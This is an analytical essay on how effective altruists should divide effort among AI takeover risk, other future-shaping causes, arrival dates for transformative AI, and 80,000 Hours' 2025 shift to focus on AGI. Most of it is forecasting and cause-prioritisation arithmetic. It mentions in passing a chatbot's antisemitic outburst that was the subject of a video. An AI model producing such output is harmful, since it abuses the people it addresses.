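He suggested that about 30% or more of the movement's teaching should cover causes outside global health, animal welfare, AI safety and biosecurity. About half of its online debate would concern the transition to AGI. Around 15% of people would work mainly on the newer causes, rising to 30% or more over time, and at least half would see them as causes they might move into within a few years. These are rough targets, and he didn't derive them from the calculation in *Better Futures*.

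MacAskill thinks that a person who moves into one of these areas will generally do more good than one more person in technical AI safety. Safety already has training programmes and, at some employers, starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares, while many of the newer causes offer almost no way to enter the field. A typical member of a university group is about 20 and needs around three years to start contributing to AI safety, which he estimated would mean 2028 at the earliest. Work on digital rights or space may still be useful after the chance to align the first powerful systems has passed.

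His biggest caution is that these fields can't yet absorb many people. He compares them to work on AI takeover and biosecurity in about 2014. For now he expects a few people to do the early research and build organisations, while most follow other careers and stay ready to switch.

Lack of money may not be the main obstacle. In a comment on the proposal, Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote that his team was open to funding field-building projects in more of these areas than it received applications for. Interest continued into April 2026, when the EA Forum held a Better Futures Highlight Week, for which Forethought reposted its case. But Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety and related work is on track to roughly triple this year, and the newer causes would have to grow as fast to avoid becoming more neglected by comparison.

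### If takeover is very likely

MacAskill acknowledged that his case might look weak to someone who thinks AI will probably take over. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that even a 90% chance of takeover isn't enough to make preventing it the priority. Suppose there is also a 90% chance that a world without takeover wastes most of its potential. The chance of a near-ideal future is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Completely solving either problem alone raises it to 10%, but halving both risks raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%.

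Ord's example favors his conclusion because it makes the two problems equally bad. MacAskill tried a version with a 90% chance of takeover and only a 50% loss of value afterwards, so that the future is worth 5% of its potential. Halving the takeover risk raises that to 27.5%, while halving the later loss raises it to only 7.5%, so someone with these beliefs should start with takeover. Once they have halved that risk, halving it again adds 11.25 percentage points, while halving the later loss adds 13.75. If each halving is equally hard, they should then switch. The argument for a mixture is therefore sound for a whole movement that can make real progress on takeover, but much weaker for someone choosing the next grant while the risk is still 90%.

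RobertM, who works at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, had a different objection. He expects superintelligence to take decisions about the future out of human hands, whether the result is good or bad. Preserving democracy would then matter mainly if it made a friendly superintelligence more likely. This objection doesn't depend on a high chance of takeover, but it requires that nothing people set up beforehand would influence what a friendly superintelligence did. Choices about an AI's character, or about whose orders it follows, seem likely to have such an influence.

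### Doubts about tractability

A commenter called cb agreed that the newer causes might be as important as AI safety but thought them much harder to work on. People working on them get little mentoring and have few ways to tell whether a project is going well, and early mistakes could send a whole field in the wrong direction. The unusually careful thinkers who might succeed, cb argued, are also the people AI safety most needs. Another commenter, Benjamin M., pointed out that AI ethicists outside effective altruism already study some of these subjects, including AI's effect on democracy, so counting only effective altruists can make a field look emptier than it is.

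Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, doubts that people can solve all these problems in time without pausing AI development, perhaps for decades. Protecting digital minds, for example, may require an understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have long sought. He also fears that a new field would fill with people whose jobs and reputations depended on believing they had answers, and that these people would make it harder to agree on a pause.

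MacAskill, who also favours slowing down, replied that the aim should be to improve the odds rather than to solve everything. He thinks the first few months of delay are the most valuable, so extending a delay from six months to a year would help at least as much as extending it from ten years to twenty. Wei Dai answered that the returns to delay may not diminish so quickly if a good future requires success on several problems at once. Suppose there are four problems, each with a 50% chance of success without any delay, and each decade of delay halves the chance of failure on each. For one problem, the first decade adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success and the second adds 12.5. The chance of success on all four rises from 6% to 32% and then to 59%, so the second decade helps slightly more than the first.

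Short delays still help in that example, and so does work that improves the odds of solving any one problem. But if solving all four is necessary, a funder gains little by making success on one nearly certain while the others stay at 50%. Michael Dickens wrote in April 2026 that preparing for a pause, through international agreements and ways to track computer chips, should rank at least as high as anything on MacAskill's list. That follows if a pause would help with most of the problems at once and if preparation makes a pause noticeably more likely, though the second condition is harder to establish.

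## Which arrival date to plan for: Forethought's 2026 estimate

A project can be very valuable or nearly useless depending on when AI takes over AI research. Building a community of safety researchers in China might take a decade to matter, while a plan for containing the first dangerous systems has to be ready before anyone builds them. Some people who worry about AI takeover prefer to plan for an early date, even if they think a later one is more likely. They argue that each person can do more if the date is early, because the risk will be higher and fewer people will have worked on the problem.

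Forethought accepted both points in its January 2026 research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, but thought they left out a lot. A later date gives people who work on AI risk more time to learn and build up resources. The date also affects how good the future will be if they prevent takeover. Forethought called the note rough and estimated only leverage, so readers have to supply their own probability for each date.

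### Three dates

Forethought compared three dates by which AI might be able to do all of AI research and development:

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets there first | Very likely a current leading US company | Probably the US, but China has a substantial chance | The US and China are about equally likely |
| What follows | Rapid gains, mostly from better software | Slower gains | Probably the slowest gains, with more chance to use human-level AI for safety work |
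| The wider world | Much like early 2026, with little use of AI outside software | Nearly a decade's experience with AI at least as good as today's | AI has been part of the economy for years |
| People working on AI risk | Rich, but unable to spend most of their money in time | More knowledge and resources, but perhaps less influence over the leading company | Twenty more years of learning and saving, perhaps in a crowded field |

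Some strategies suit one date better than another. Shares in today's leading AI companies are most useful to a donor if AI research is automated by 2027, because over a longer period the market might crash or new companies might take the lead. Recruiting school pupils and supporting a candidate for state office make little sense for 2027 but much more for 2035, since the candidate may need years to reach a more powerful position.

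Forethought expects slower progress after transformative AI if it arrives later. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or producing more chips. Software improvements take effect fastest, and AI will probably automate that work first. If it takes until 2045 to automate AI research, software may have been harder to improve than people expected, and the intelligence explosion is more likely to depend on building chip factories.

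A slower intelligence explosion gives governments more warning and safety researchers more time to use trusted, weaker models to monitor stronger ones. But today's models learn from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to train them to act on human values, and later systems might learn in a more dangerous way. Forethought still thinks the risk of takeover is probably lower at later dates.

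### How much risk people can remove

If the risk is lower, there is less of it for anyone to remove. Forethought says effective altruism has grown by roughly 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. But other people's efforts matter too, and governments and other philanthropists would also have had eight more years to notice the danger.

If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks likely, a small group's impact is roughly proportional to its share of the total effort. Growth therefore increases the group's impact only if its resources grow faster than everyone else's. If they grow fourfold while total effort grows tenfold, the group's share falls by 60%, and so does its effect on the risk.

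Skilled people can also be useful sooner than money. A researcher who already knows the field can start work immediately, but a funder with tens of billions of dollars would struggle to find enough good projects before the end of 2027, because new organisations have to hire and train people first. A slow explosion might also let funders pay for huge numbers of human-level AI researchers without training each one separately.

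### How good the future would be

The value of preventing takeover also depends on what happens next. In the note's appendix, two estimators, Mia and Will, each gave a rough estimate of the value of a future without takeover. They assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future, and that reaching one requires four things:

- Fewer than 20 people don't gain control of almost all the world's resources.
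- No pandemic, war or other catastrophe ends civilisation or badly damages its prospects.
- Enough of the people with power have values that would become very good after careful thought.
- Those people don't fix their values too early or let bad ideas corrupt them, and they manage to make deals with people who want different things.

Each probability is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on everything higher on the list having gone well, so they can be multiplied without the error of multiplying correlated averages. For example, Mia's calculation for 2035 is 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.275.

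| | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or deal-making | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
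| Product printed in the note | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The note contains an arithmetic mistake. Mia's inputs for 2045 give 0.157, so the future is worth about 1.75 times as much in her 2035 scenario as in her 2045 one, not 1.93 times. Will's printed figure for 2045 is also slightly off, and his ratio should be 1.62 instead of 1.58. Neither correction changes the order, and both estimators still put 2035 ahead of 2027, by 31% for Mia and 56% for Will.

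Will's totals are much lower than Mia's mainly because he thinks good enough values are rarer. He gives some weight to the idea that only people already sympathetic to a broadly utilitarian view would have them. The difference in totals doesn't affect the choice of date, which depends only on the ratios.

Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future is worth less if automation comes in 2027. The table only partly supports this. Moving from 2027 to 2035 improves the first row by a factor of 1.05 for Mia and 1.08 for Will. The values row improves more (1.14 and 1.22), as does the last row (1.10 and 1.21). Some of that larger improvement is still about power, since a world run by 100 people would pass the first test and might well fail the third. But if the last two rows were the same in 2027 as in 2035, 2035's advantage over 2027 would shrink to about 4% for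 Mia and 6% for Will.

Those two rows are also the hardest to defend. Mia called her figures for both "illegible guesses", and Will felt particularly unsure about the last. They had expected later dates to have better futures, because an early intelligence explosion seemed chaotic. After the exercise, they warned that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily put 2027 first. They thought the numbers mattered less than the general point that anyone comparing dates should ask how good the future they are trying to save would be.

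The appendix gives a funder little reason to believe that 2035 really is better than 2027. It does suggest that these differences in value are less than a factor of two, so a large difference in probability or in what someone can achieve will usually outweigh them.

### The assumption about China

Mia and Will rated 2045 so low largely because China is more likely to be in front by then. They thought that a Chinese lead would be much more likely than an American one to leave a handful of people in control. Mia's reasoning uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else:

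chance of extreme concentration = (chance China gets the advantage × 50%) + (chance the US gets it × chance of a US coup)

Her inputs give these results:

- 2027: 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 24%
- 2035: 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 21%
- 2045: 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.07 = 27%

An American coup gets less likely over time and Chinese dominance gets more likely, so the total barely moves. (The last figure implies a 73% chance of avoiding extreme concentration, slightly below the 75% she used.)

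The forecast that China might catch up is plausible. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, pointed out that by 2035 American export controls would have given China 13 years to build its own chip industry. By then China might also have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's biggest source of chips. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario AI 2027, estimated that China was about seven months behind and saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. But nobody can infer much about a race in 2045 from that gap.

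China may still become dominant even if transformative AI arrives early. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a later forecast from the same project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought that if a US company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Mia's 10% chance of Chinese dominance in the 2027 scenario might therefore be too low.

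The 50% figure is harder to support than the forecast about who leads, because it requires a view about how China's leaders would use unprecedented power, possibly two decades from now, when both countries may have very different governments. Will also considered the opposing argument that if AI produces persuasive and harmful ideas, a state that controls information might protect people from them better than an open society could.

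If Chinese dominance were no more likely than American dominance to end in a tiny group's rule, Mia's first row would become 79%, 92% and 94%. With her other rows unchanged, the totals would be 0.22 for 2027, 0.31 for 2035 and 0.20 for 2045, so 2045 would still come last. But Mia also considered China when she filled in her lower rows. If 2045 had the same values and reflection figures as 2035, its total would be 0.32, about level with 2035. Someone who rejects the assumption about China therefore has little reason to rate 2045 below 2035, unless they share Mia's other worry, that AI will distort people's values more if it has longer to do so.

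### Who should plan for which date

Forethought concluded that people who already understand AI risk and can start at once should probably plan for the early end of a two-to-ten-year range. On the recalculated figures, this requires them to be able to remove 31–56% more takeover risk in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one, which Forethought found plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers. It advised funders who want to prevent takeover to plan for dates closer to 2035, because they can put more money to good use by then.

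For people trying to improve the future in which no takeover happens, Forethought tentatively recommended planning for dates like 2045. Their work matters only if humanity avoids takeover, which is more likely if transformative AI arrives later. This is the weakest of the three recommendations. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 70% in the 2027 scenario and 90% in the 2045 one, and a person could improve the surviving future equally in both, their leverage would be only 1.29 times as high in 2045. Losing 22% of their influence by then would cancel the advantage.

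They might lose much more than that. Many people in the AI safety community work at the leading companies or know people who do. Those companies consider unusual concerns, such as the welfare of digital minds, that might not be considered in a government project or in China. Forethought recognised this and was unsure whether people could improve the future more if AI arrived early or late. It didn't estimate the difference, so its preference for 2045 is based only on the survival advantage.

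One commenter on Ord's essay made the related complaint that research on problems other than alignment rarely explains how anyone would solve them if TAI came soon. The commenter thought a pause was the best available answer. A researcher working on laws for digital minds can reasonably plan for 2045, but the work may have no effect if TAI arrives in 2028.

### How likely is each date?

To use any of this, a donor or worker needs probabilities for the dates. Forecasters rarely predict exactly the same event, and a gap of many years between two forecasts may come partly from their definitions. The AI Futures Project alone uses several:

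- An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

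The superhuman AI researcher is the closest milestone to Forethought's. It is slightly easier to reach, because an AI could outperform human researchers who work without it and still do better with their help.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. By November, all the forecasters who contributed to the project's latest update expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

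The biggest reason for the change was METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model, which predicted the fastest progress, had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

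They then extrapolated in several ways. Continuing the recent trend in AI's ability to choose good research directions put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending a trend in how much Anthropic's employees thought AI sped up their work gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the project's own model that matched the new speed gave a median of February 2027. The last result calls for particular caution because that model had just failed and the forecasters couldn't yet explain why.

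Others who follow the evidence closely were less confident. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought the METR report surprised people more than it should have, because AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he noted that METR had found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic had removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version. Outsiders therefore can't check one of the findings that matter most for the forecast.

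The strongest contrary evidence comes from ordinary work inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares popular forecasts with OpenAI's data on the tasks its staff give to AI. From June to October, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's tests would predict. Naam argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messy. However, his data is weak evidence about Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, and the November forecast depends mainly on Anthropic.

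Forecasts of broader milestones tend to be later. Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and was doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval ran from three years to a hundred. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. An AI company could automate its own research some time before the whole world's science doubled its pace, so he and Lifland disagree by less than the difference between their dates.

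Ord also cited two forecasts by others. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. An AI that automated AI research might still not meet this standard if it were mediocre at other remote work, such as bookkeeping. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Both forecasts predate the METR report.

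### Putting probability and leverage together

Suppose a worker could cut the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points if AI automates its own research by 2027, or by 1 point if it does so in 2035, and has to prepare for one of the two. Using Mia's printed values for the future, and counting the benefit in percentage points of its best possible value, the calculation is:

expected gain = probability of the date × cut in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

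If 2027 has a 10% probability and 2035 has 30%, the gains are:

- preparing for 2027: 0.10 × 1.5 × 0.21 = 0.032
- preparing for 2035: 0.30 × 1 × 0.27 = 0.081

At 40% and 20%, they are:

- preparing for 2027: 0.40 × 1.5 × 0.21 = 0.126
- preparing for 2035: 0.20 × 1 × 0.27 = 0.054

The worker has more leverage in the 2027 scenario in both cases, but should still prepare for 2035 in the first. Planning for 2027 is better on Mia's figures if that date is at least about 87% as likely as 2035, and on Will's if it is at least about 4% more likely. Whether one uses Mia's or Will's figures therefore matters only when the two dates are almost equally likely, while switching from a forecast like Ord's to one like Lifland's can easily change which date is better to plan for.

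The November forecast needs adjusting for use in this formula, because it assumes no deliberate slowdown. If a worker thinks a 2027 arrival has a 60% chance without a slowdown, and that there is a 50% chance of a slowdown large enough to rule out 2027, the figure to use is 30%.

The time left to prepare for the 2027 scenario also shrank, from almost two years when Forethought published its note in January to little more than one when Lifland and colleagues raised the scenario's probability. A worker who could have removed 1.5 points of risk in two years might now remove only 0.5. Even at a 40% probability, preparing for 2027 would then gain 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.042, less than the 0.054 from preparing for 2035. News that the date is close gives people already doing the work a reason to hurry, but it may be a reason for a first-year student to prepare for a later scenario.

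One reader of the note's forum version thought that people working on AI neglect medium and long timelines, perhaps because of social biases. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Ord's essay that most people should focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He thinks useful projects are easier to design for a world that hasn't changed much, and that higher risk usually gives people more opportunity to help.

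He also expects work aimed at an early date to help more if automation comes late than work aimed at a late date would help if it comes early. The worked example ignores this. At probabilities of 10% and 30%, suppose the project for 2035 achieves nothing if automation comes by 2027, while the project for 2027 still removes some risk if automation comes in 2035. The early project then has the higher total if that leftover benefit is more than about 0.61 points. A benefit that large seems realistic for research on how to monitor AI systems, but much less so for a plan built around the people who run today's AI companies. Forethought agreed that some early work carries over but warned that something would be lost if people put off all long-term work.

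Greenblatt allowed that work on improving the future might have higher leverage at later dates, though he doubted it. He and Forethought therefore largely agree that people who can work on takeover risk immediately should plan for early dates, but they disagree more about everyone else.

Ord thinks governments and academics prepare too little for an early date, but he worries that AI risk specialists may prepare too much. He was once reluctant to write another book because it would take about five years to have much effect. In March he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He guessed that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have much effect should still choose it about half the time.

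That estimate depends heavily on the forecast. If the chance of transformative AI within five years is 60%, the book keeps only 40% of its value, so it has to be two and a half times as good as the best quick alternative. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in under three months. Forecasts that shift this fast are a poor basis for choosing a five-year project that would be worthwhile only if one of them is right. Mowshowitz sensibly concluded that a plan is no good if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it has no fallback if they take longer.

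## 80,000 Hours' 2025 decision to concentrate on AGI

In March 2025 the careers adviser 80,000 Hours chose to plan for AGI arriving early. It announced that it would focus new effort on helping people make that arrival go well. Articles and podcasts on other problems would stay online, but staff would promote them less, add very little to them, and do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI.

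The 2025 decision reduced the staff time 80,000 Hours spent on problems other than AI, which it had already ranked as the most pressing problem since 2016. About 12 of the 38 main podcast episodes released in 2024 were about AI, and the podcast team planned to raise that share to around 80%. The career advisers had less to change because they already gave priority to people interested in AI risk.

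*We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons for 80,000 Hours' decision. The first is that AGI by 2030 is plausible, though far from guaranteed. On the EA Forum, one commenter objected to part of the evidence, a Metaculus question that an AI could satisfy without being able to replace most office workers. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy for AGI. He had cited it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved.

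The second reason was that people have the most influence before laws and norms for AI settle. This reason doesn't depend on AGI arriving by 2030, since rules adopted in 2027 could still matter if it arrives in 2040. Those rules could also end the period of greatest influence early.

The third reason was that 80,000 Hours is well placed to help people use the opportunity. The other two reasons apply equally to every organisation in the movement, but an animal charity could accept both and sensibly carry on as before, because its staff may have few of the skills that AI safety needs.

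### Deciding what still counts

Staff now choose between projects by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?" They deliberately don't ask how closely the work relates to AI.

Much of biosecurity fits the focus on AGI. AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, so work that makes pandemics easier to stop also makes advanced AI less dangerous. 80,000 Hours (2026) lists AI-enabled biological risks among its main concerns, along with power-seeking AI systems and extreme concentration of power among people. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, are a harder case because they would be dangerous with or without AI. The organisation gave its recent work on them as an example of a judgement call.

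Malaria fails the test because, as a staff member argued in the forum discussion, even halving malaria deaths within a year wouldn't make AGI noticeably more likely to be aligned. The same person thought the case for saving those lives was still strong. The test measures progress towards one goal, so a topic can fail it and still be an excellent use of another organisation's time.

80,000 Hours' focus on AGI still allows some work that is mostly about other things. Staff went ahead with a new edition of their general career guide because they expected it to reach more people and teach them to think about impact. Penguin Random House was due to publish it in May 2026, with two added chapters on AI.

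People who agree on this test can still use it to recommend opposite careers, because a job at an AI company might fail it. Geoffrey Miller, a commenter, thought 80,000 Hours had done a lot of harm by encouraging young effective altruists to join these companies, which hired them and kept racing to build AGI. He saw no safe way to build it for centuries and wanted the organisation to argue for stopping. Arden Koehler, who leads the 80,000 Hours website, replied that working out how a long pause could succeed would fit the new focus. But she was less pessimistic about AGI than Miller, and doubted that the whole world would give up such a profitable technology.

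The test also matters more for some programmes than for others. Writing a new article on global health takes time that the writer could spend on AI, while listing a global health vacancy takes almost no staff time. The job board therefore still lists such roles, but its staff spend less time looking for them and rely more on outside evaluators such as GiveWell.

### When specialising helps the whole movement

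80,000 Hours didn't claim that everyone should work on AI. It acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected and suggested that someone might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

One commenter objected that the movement should have an organisation that gives career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours is the obvious candidate. Another replied that the same reasoning would support 80,000 Hours specialising in AI career advice, if nobody else could do that well at short notice. The exchange left open which of the two roles others could more easily fill.

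Let *A* be the good 80,000 Hours does as an AI specialist and *B* the good it does as a broad adviser. Let *a* and *b* be the good that other organisations do in each role if 80,000 Hours leaves it to them. Specialising is better for the movement when

*A* + *b* > *B* + *a*, or equivalently *A* − *a* > *B* − *b*

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 8, *a* is 6 and *b* is 5. Specialising gives a total of 15 (*A* + *b*), and staying broad gives 14 (*B* + *a*). If other organisations are weak at broad advice, so that *b* is only 1, specialising gives 11 and staying broad still gives 14. 80,000 Hours itself does more good by specialising in both cases, but in the second case the movement as a whole does less.

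The figures are invented, and the real *b* is hard to estimate. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours announcement thought that newer, smaller projects couldn't soon replace thirteen years of refinement, high search rankings and public trust. Some of the alternatives are very small. HIP, another careers organisation, ran all its 2025 programmes with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff, though it has since hired two directors and received a grant that extends its funding by two years. But career advice isn't a natural monopoly, and several groups already offer it. Probably Good covers a range of causes, with more emphasis on global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers serves people who want to help animals. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the wider movement, said it would keep promoting the movement's principles rather than one cause and saw a chance to fill some of the gaps.

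The website's older material also reduces the loss from this shift. In November 2026 the 80,000 Hours website still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems. A guide to choosing between causes can stay useful for years, but advice about particular charities and jobs goes out of date much sooner.

If nobody fills the gap, people who haven't chosen a cause will probably lose the most. Someone already committed to animal welfare can go to a specialist, but a 20-year-old deciding between animal welfare, health and AI needs an adviser who knows all three.

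Several commenters wanted a separate AI brand, which would have let 80,000 Hours keep offering broad career advice. Koehler replied that the change was urgent and that a new organisation would take a lot of time and work. She also thought the existing site should tell readers what its staff believed about AI. Her reply is a good one if AGI may arrive by 2030. But a new organisation offering broad career advice would also need years to build an audience, so the urgency doesn't make 80,000 Hours easier to replace.

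### Newcomers and credibility

80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said the organization was important in getting them involved in effective altruism, a larger share than named anything else. The survey shows how much the movement could lose if the AI focus puts people off, but it can't show how many people that would be, because it covers only those who stayed.

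An organiser of a student group at the University of Chicago said the group would probably stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. The organisers had already felt uneasy about presenting it as a guide to all causes when it leaned so heavily towards AI. Another commenter thought the change was an improvement because students would now know what kind of advice to expect. 80,000 Hours is now more honest about its focus, but the change doesn't give the group anywhere else to send people.

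Romain, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, found effective altruism while looking for general advice about doing good. He was fairly sure he would have skipped a site about AI, but he later came to see existential risk as a top priority and gave the largest share of his donations to AI.

If 5% of a broad site's 1,000 readers go on to work on AI, that is 50 people. A narrower site with 700 readers would need more than 7.1% of them to do so to do better, and a higher share still if careers in other causes count too. Staff accepted that their audience might shrink, and Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme, called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit". They thought the change was still worthwhile because AI no longer seems so abstract, and because urgency may attract older people whom the previous message didn't reach.

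The other worry was that if AI stalls at an impressive but ordinary level, readers may distrust an adviser that told them to reorganise their careers around it. Koehler admitted that this could hurt the organisation's reputation and impact, but said that a stall would also be better for the world and that she would still be glad to have shared an uncertain view honestly. Another commenter asked why people worried only about being wrong, when being early and right about the biggest cause would earn trust.

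Counting both possibilities is reasonable, but they affect different people. If the bet on AGI failed, student groups and animal charities would share the embarrassment even though they hadn't chosen it. AI hasn't stalled so far, and the bigger danger to credibility now may be that some readers took "plausible by 2030" as a promise.

### What happened next

80,000 Hours has grown since the decision. It had the equivalent of about 37 full-time staff and contractors in 2024 and 50 main staff by early 2026, according to its *Half-year update*. In May 2026 Koehler advertised eight more positions and called the shortage of staff one of the organisation's biggest constraints.

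80,000 Hours' most visible success is in video. A 34-minute film about the AI 2027 scenario had 5.1 million views by September 2025, and a later one about a chatbot's antisemitic outburst passed three million. These figures suggest that videos about AI can attract a large audience, though view counts don't measure whether anyone changed jobs.

Visits to the website fell in 2025, after reaching 6.6 million in 2024. 80,000 Hours attributes this mainly to spending less on marketing aimed at newsletter subscribers. Because it cut marketing in the same year as it narrowed its focus, the fall is weak evidence of how many readers the narrower focus drove away.

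Headhunting gives better evidence of impact. Staff search a database and send hiring managers a list of candidates. In the first half of 2025, they counted 15 people who took roles that would otherwise probably have gone unfilled. The employers hadn't been considering any of these people, and none had applied another way. De Santis reports in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that the service helped place more than 40 people between the start of 2025 and August 2026. That total may include people the employers would have found anyway.

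The team ran 187 searches in its latest quarter, compared with 129 in the whole of 2024. Much of the increase probably comes from automation, since language models cut the human time needed for some searches from several hours to five minutes. Roughly half the people hired for the roles it searches for were never in its database, so it still misses many good candidates.

Results from the job board are harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found work or other opportunities through the board in 2024, before the decision. A later survey of 91 employers found about 181 more placements, but 80,000 Hours didn't report in its update how many were in AI or how many happened after March 2025. Employers were as satisfied as before, with a median score of 8 out of 10, although they received more weak candidates.

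Headhunting also suits short timelines better than much of the organisation's other work does. The website mostly serves people at the younger end of the 18-to-45 range. MacAskill estimates that preparation takes three years, so a student who takes the site's advice in 2026 will be ready too late if AI companies automate their research in 2027. 80,000 Hours restarted headhunting in 2023 partly because it wanted results sooner, and its advisers now approach people who could contribute to AI safety quickly. Short timelines make AI more important but also make career advice for beginners less useful, so 80,000 Hours has to weigh the two effects against each other.

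### What would reverse the decision

80,000 Hours said in 2025 that it would need fairly strong evidence to change course. It planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as news about the likely path of AI or about its own ability to help. One commenter asked it to go further and publicly promise to return to a broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated sum or models missed a named benchmark by 2030. This promise would reassure people working on other causes that a temporary emergency wouldn't become permanent.

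The 2025 review, the half-year update and the 2026 strategy contain no such threshold. In the strategy, 80,000 Hours commits to changing its activities if it stops believing that AI is the most pressing problem, but this gives outsiders nothing to check. The strategy also gives a cautious date, "likely by 2040", for AI that can do most valuable mental work, so that the document won't age quickly. If 2030 passes without AGI, that won't make anything in the strategy false. 80,000 Hours now aims to publish an update every six months, but in September 2026 the latest on its *Organisational reviews* page covered the end of 2025.

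A badly chosen threshold could be worse than none. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) recalls that Wiblin recorded a video about why many experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year, but opinion was shifting back by the time he published it. A rule based on expert forecasts might have led 80,000 Hours to abandon its plan just before the evidence for it improved. Requiring a forecast to stay later than a set date for two years would reduce that risk.

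Developments other than slow AI progress could also undermine the plan. Governments might settle the important rules, which would remove the second reason even if AGI were close. Employers might start finding good candidates without help, which would weaken the third. 80,000 Hours could test for this by setting a minimum number of hires a year that employers wouldn't have made without its help, then checking its headhunting records against that number.

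80,000 Hours has already used this kind of evidence to reverse a smaller bet. From 2023 to mid-2025, it spent $4.8 million on online advertising and YouTube sponsorships. After an internal analysis found that the advertisements weren't attracting promising users cheaply enough, the organization planned to cut its yearly marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million.

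## Whether AI undercuts other causes: the case of farmed animals

Some effective altruists suspect that AI has made work on other causes pointless, though 80,000 Hours did not claim this when it chose to focus on AI. Rethink Priorities had often heard people working on other problems doubt their own projects for this reason, and potential funders had doubts too. Its researchers examined the idea in their 2025 essay on short timelines.

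AI undercuts a project if it makes the project less valuable. For example, AI would undercut a campaign against cages for hens if it put egg farms out of business before they switched to barns. AI work outweighs the campaign if it does more good, even though the campaign is as useful as ever. The essay deals only with undercutting.

### Three arguments for dropping other causes

Rethink Priorities considered three arguments:

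- Superintelligent AI that does what people want will solve the other problems, so people needn't.
- AI that escapes human control will kill everyone or do something worse, so progress on other problems won't matter.
- AI will change the world so much that today's plans will stop working, so people should build up resources and wait.

All three assume that the value of the future depends almost entirely on how the transition to advanced AI goes, and that only direct work on AI can improve that transition. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that this is a stronger claim than many people who favour AI work would make.

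The essay argues that even if AI will eventually solve everything, five years of progress before then is still worth having. It also argues that people who expect this should explain how AI would do it, since many problems persist for reasons other than a shortage of intelligence. Its third argument, that the same reasoning would let people leave AI safety to AI, is weaker. Somebody has to make the first powerful systems safe before anyone can trust them with other work, whereas a campaign for hens has no such deadline.

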